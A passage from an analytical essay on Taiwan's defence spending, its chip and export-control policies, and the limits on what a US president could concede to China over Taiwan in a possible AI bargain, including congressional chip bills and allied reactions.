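Taipei has also tried to show that it will pay for its own defence, but the opposition-controlled legislature has limited the spending. Lai proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $39 billion) for 2026 to 2033. The legislature cut NT$470 billion from it, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán planea destinar 4.600 millones de dólares adicionales a Defensa en 2026* (2026). The roughly $25 billion it approved in May can be spent only on American weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan proposes extra $4.6 billion in defence spending for 2026*. Taiwan therefore has money for missiles that Washington is holding back but less for those it could build itself, such as its Strong Bow interceptor,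 so the cut increases the effect of an American delay.

The opposition accepts some defence spending at home. In August it passed a drone bill, capped at NT$240 billion, that favours Taiwanese manufacturers, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). The government's competing plan was smaller, at NT$210 billion. In September the cabinet asked for another NT$145.7 billion that the opposition had earlier rejected, including money for Strong Bow and more than 40,000 attack drones (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget*, 2026).

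Approved money arrives slowly too. The legislature passed the 2026 budget on 14 August after a record delay of 266 days (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact*, 2026). In October a committee had still not reviewed more than 150 requests to release frozen defence funds (UA.News, *More than 150 requests to unfreeze defense funds remain unreviewed in Taiwan*). For 2027 the cabinet proposes defence spending of NT$1.12 trillion, or 3.01% of GDP (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet approves 2027 budget proposal, defense spending at 3.01% of GDP*, 2026).

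American pressure may not speed up increases in Taiwan's defence spending. In the Academia Sinica survey, 53.5% favoured raising it to 3% of GDP. When the question included a US request for an increase, support fell to 49.7% and opposition rose from 31.1% to 40%.

### The trade agreement and Taiwan's own chip rules

Taiwan also relies on its chip industry to keep American support. Under the trade agreement of February 2026, the United States lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in American chip production, and their government promised to guarantee another $250 billion of credit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* adds that Taiwan will buy fuel, aircraft and power equipment worth $84.8 billion. The investment figure includes the $165 billion that TSMC had already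 pledged, so only about $85 billion of the minimum was new.

Taipei will let its companies build abroad, but Cheng Li-chiun, the vice premier, says that the most advanced research and manufacturing must happen in Taiwan first. In late 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which factories abroad would stay two generations behind. In practice, TSMC's Arizona plant started on the previous generation of chips about two years after the company began mass-producing 3-nanometre chips in Tainan in December 2022. TSMC now plans to bring its 2-nanometre process to Arizona a year early, which will test how firm the rule is. While the rule holds, factories in Arizona cannot fully replace the ones in Taiwan, which helps preserve the silicon shield.

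Liao Ming-hui, a researcher at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, thinks Taiwan has asked for too little in return for its cooperation. Writing in the Taipei Times before the May summit, he argued that it should ask for clear security commitments and faster arms deliveries in exchange for its investments and energy purchases. But companies build factories over many years, and a president can withdraw an assurance in one interview. Washington would face the same problem with a Chinese promise on AI.

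The agreement also includes Taiwanese commitments on export controls, where Taiwan's own law had a gap. Taiwanese companies assemble most of the world's AI servers, but sending one to China without permission has not been a crime in Taiwan. When Keelung prosecutors detained three people in May over about 50 Nvidia servers, they had to allege document forgery instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*. Taiwan had required licences since June 2025 for shipments to Huawei and SMIC, but not to other Chinese buyers.

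On 12 October the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its control list and make it a crime to ship restricted AI hardware to China. He gave no starting date (The Straits Times, *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*). Offenders would face up to five years in prison (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*). The ministry plans to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*).

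Once in force, the law would give Taipei some say over any deal involving chips. If Washington loosened its chip controls in return for calm in the Taiwan Strait, servers assembled in Taiwan could still need Taiwanese permission until Taipei changed its own list.

### How Taipei could frustrate a deal or make its own

An AI agreement that relied on counting chips would need TSMC's sales records and access to its factories. A Taiwanese government that felt betrayed could withhold both, or enforce its smuggling law laxly. It could also build more of its own missiles and drones, and ask its many supporters in Congress for help. In the extreme case, it might revive its interest in nuclear weapons, which it pursued in secret until the United States shut down the programme in 1988. Or it might declare independence, as Paal feared.

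Most of these would hurt Taiwan too. In 2025 it sold $198 billion of goods to the United States, its largest export market, and it has no other major arms supplier. Slow cooperation seems much more likely than open defiance. But delays could be enough to ruin an inspection system, because Gan's model leaves so little time to catch a cheat.

Taipei could also go to Beijing first. The KMT governed from 2008 to 2016 and improved relations with Beijing by accepting a loose version of "one China". It could try the same approach again if it won the presidential election due in January 2028, and might ask for renewed dialogue, trade and fewer military flights. Voters would limit how far it could go. In the Taiwan Inspiration Association's poll, 66.1% rejected KMT chairwoman Cheng Li-wun's statement that "we are all Chinese".

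This possibility reduces what Washington could get in return for a concession on Taiwan. Beijing has little reason to limit its AI in 2027 for something that a friendlier government in Taipei might give it a year later. An American concession would also weaken Taipei's position in its own talks with Beijing, because Beijing could offer less to a government that had lost its main supporter.

### What Congress can and cannot stop

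The courts have done little to help Congress stop presidents from changing Taiwan policy. When Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him, and in December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. In 2015 the Court held that only the president can recognise foreign governments. A president could declare that the United States "opposes" Taiwan independence without Congress's approval.

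The arms-sales process also favours a president who wants to delay a sale. For a large government-to-government sale, the administration must notify Congress, which then has 30 days to pass a joint resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution. Congress has never blocked a sale this way, and it has no way to start one. The Taiwan Relations Act does little to prevent delay, because its arms clause sets no dates.

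Members of Congress have pressed for support for Taiwan mostly by writing letters. Shortly before the May summit, senators including the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen and the Republican Thom Tillis told Trump that support for Taiwan was "not up for negotiation" (2paragraphs' *GOP and Dem Senators Urge Trump To Tell China* (2026)). A week later Trump called the arms package a negotiating chip. In September four Republicans asked the administration to release more than $15 billion of stalled assistance, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election*. Twenty-one Democratic senators then asked for faster delivery of aid already approved (webindia123's *US senators urge Trump to expedite defence deliveries to Taiwan* (2026)).

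Congress has more influence over spending. Focus Taiwan reports that in June the House Armed Services Committee voted 44 to 12 for a 2027 defence bill with up to $1 billion for Taiwan. The Senate committee's version would authorise a weapons stockpile for the island, according to Taiwan News. A stockpile could shorten the wait for missiles in a crisis, but a president can leave an authorised programme unused.

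Congress is being much stricter about chips. Three bills, all attached to the same defence legislation, would limit what China can get:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It also covers Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a way of tracking their location or inventory.
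- The Match Act would have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then extend American limits to foreign toolmakers such as ASML.

By 4 December every congressional leader whose consent was needed had agreed to include the bills in the final text, which both houses still had to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The administration had helped draft the measures but, as of early November, had not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). An earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act, which passed its House committee by 42 votes to 2, would have given Congress 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). It would therefore have shared a weakness with the arms-sales process that a ban written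 into law avoids.

| What a president might offer China | Can he deliver it alone? |
|---|---|
| A statement that the US "opposes" independence | Yes |
| A delayed arms sale | Yes, by not notifying Congress |
| A permanent end to arms sales | Only while he is in office, and against the Taiwan Relations Act |
| Licences for Blackwell-class chips | Yes at present, but not for at least 18 months if the defence bill passes |

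The ban on selling China good AI chips could push a president who wanted a deal towards concessions on Taiwan, because it would make it harder to offer chips in exchange for calm. If the ban began in January 2027, it would run until at least July 2028, which covers most of the period when American licences would probably be worth most to China. It would also strengthen the American bargaining position, because Beijing would have less reason to wait for American policy to change.

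Beijing must also ask how long a concession would last. Trump leaves office in January 2029, about two years after the G20 summit. Suppose that China values an end to arms sales at 10 a year for ten years, and thinks his successor has an even chance of resuming them. The concession is then worth

2 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 × 10 = 60

to China instead of 100, and China should offer correspondingly less AI restraint for it. George H. W. Bush's sale of F-16s in 1992 gives Beijing good reason to make this kind of calculation. Congress could make a concession last longer by voting for it, but neither party's leaders have shown any interest in doing so.

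### Japan, South Korea and the Philippines

American allies in Asia can't veto a bargain over Taiwan, but they can respond to it. Chatham House's *Trump's approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026), written days after the Beijing summit, reports that they increasingly doubt American reliability. It warns that allies who feel "managed rather than defended" may take stronger measures of their own, possibly including nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea are already spending more on defence, and Japan has loosened its old ban on arms exports.

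There is little evidence that Taiwan policy is driving this. North Korea, China's growing navy and Washington's demands for higher spending would push both countries the same way. Most South Koreans have told pollsters for more than a decade that they want nuclear weapons, so their answers can't be a reaction to the events of 2026.

Japan's worry about Taiwan itself is clearer. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on the island could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to use force alongside an ally. Tokyo has also appointed a serving official as its unofficial defence attaché in Taipei, according to Ali, Bijarani and colleagues in *Global Taiwan Brief Vol. 11, Issue 9*. The Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, said in August 2025 that a full-scale war over Taiwan would draw his country in because it is so close.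 The Senate committee's defence bill would open the Taiwan aid programme to the Philippines, which suggests that its members see the defence of the two as a single problem.

### Whether one concession would unravel the alliances

Glaser thinks that giving up Taiwan would do little damage to American credibility elsewhere, and a good deal of scholarship supports him. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) finds that leaders in the 1930s and in the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba judged their opponents' threats by the other side's present power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. Iain Henry's *What Allies Want* (2020) finds that during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954 and 1955, several American allies were more afraid that Washington would support Taiwan too firmly and drag them into a war than that it would desert the island.

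By contrast, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes faced more challenges later. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) is often cited against worrying about reputation. He thinks an enemy usually attributes a retreat to circumstances, but a disappointed ally is more likely to blame the character of the country that retreated.

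The closest historical test came in 1979, when the United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan and its alliances with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines all survived. But the United States kept selling Taiwan arms, and China was too weak to take the island. South Korea had reacted far more sharply earlier in the decade, beginning a secret nuclear weapons programme when Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American soldiers from the country. That fits Press's view, since South Korea was responding to a change in its own protection.

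The Taiwan Inspiration Association's poll fits it too. More people in Taiwan expected troops from Japan than from the United States. Japan has fought no war since 1945 and has never promised to defend Taiwan, so respondents can't have been judging it by its record. They may have been thinking of how close Japan is, or of what Takaichi had said two months earlier.

Press's argument is reassuring about a change of wording or a short delay in arms sales, since neither changes the balance of power around Japan much, but it is much less reassuring about ending the commitment to defend Taiwan. The Japanese island of Yonaguni is about 110 kilometres from Taiwan, so if China took Taiwan, it could base forces within sight of Japanese territory on a clear day. Japan would then have to rethink its defences even if it still believed every promise the US had made to it.
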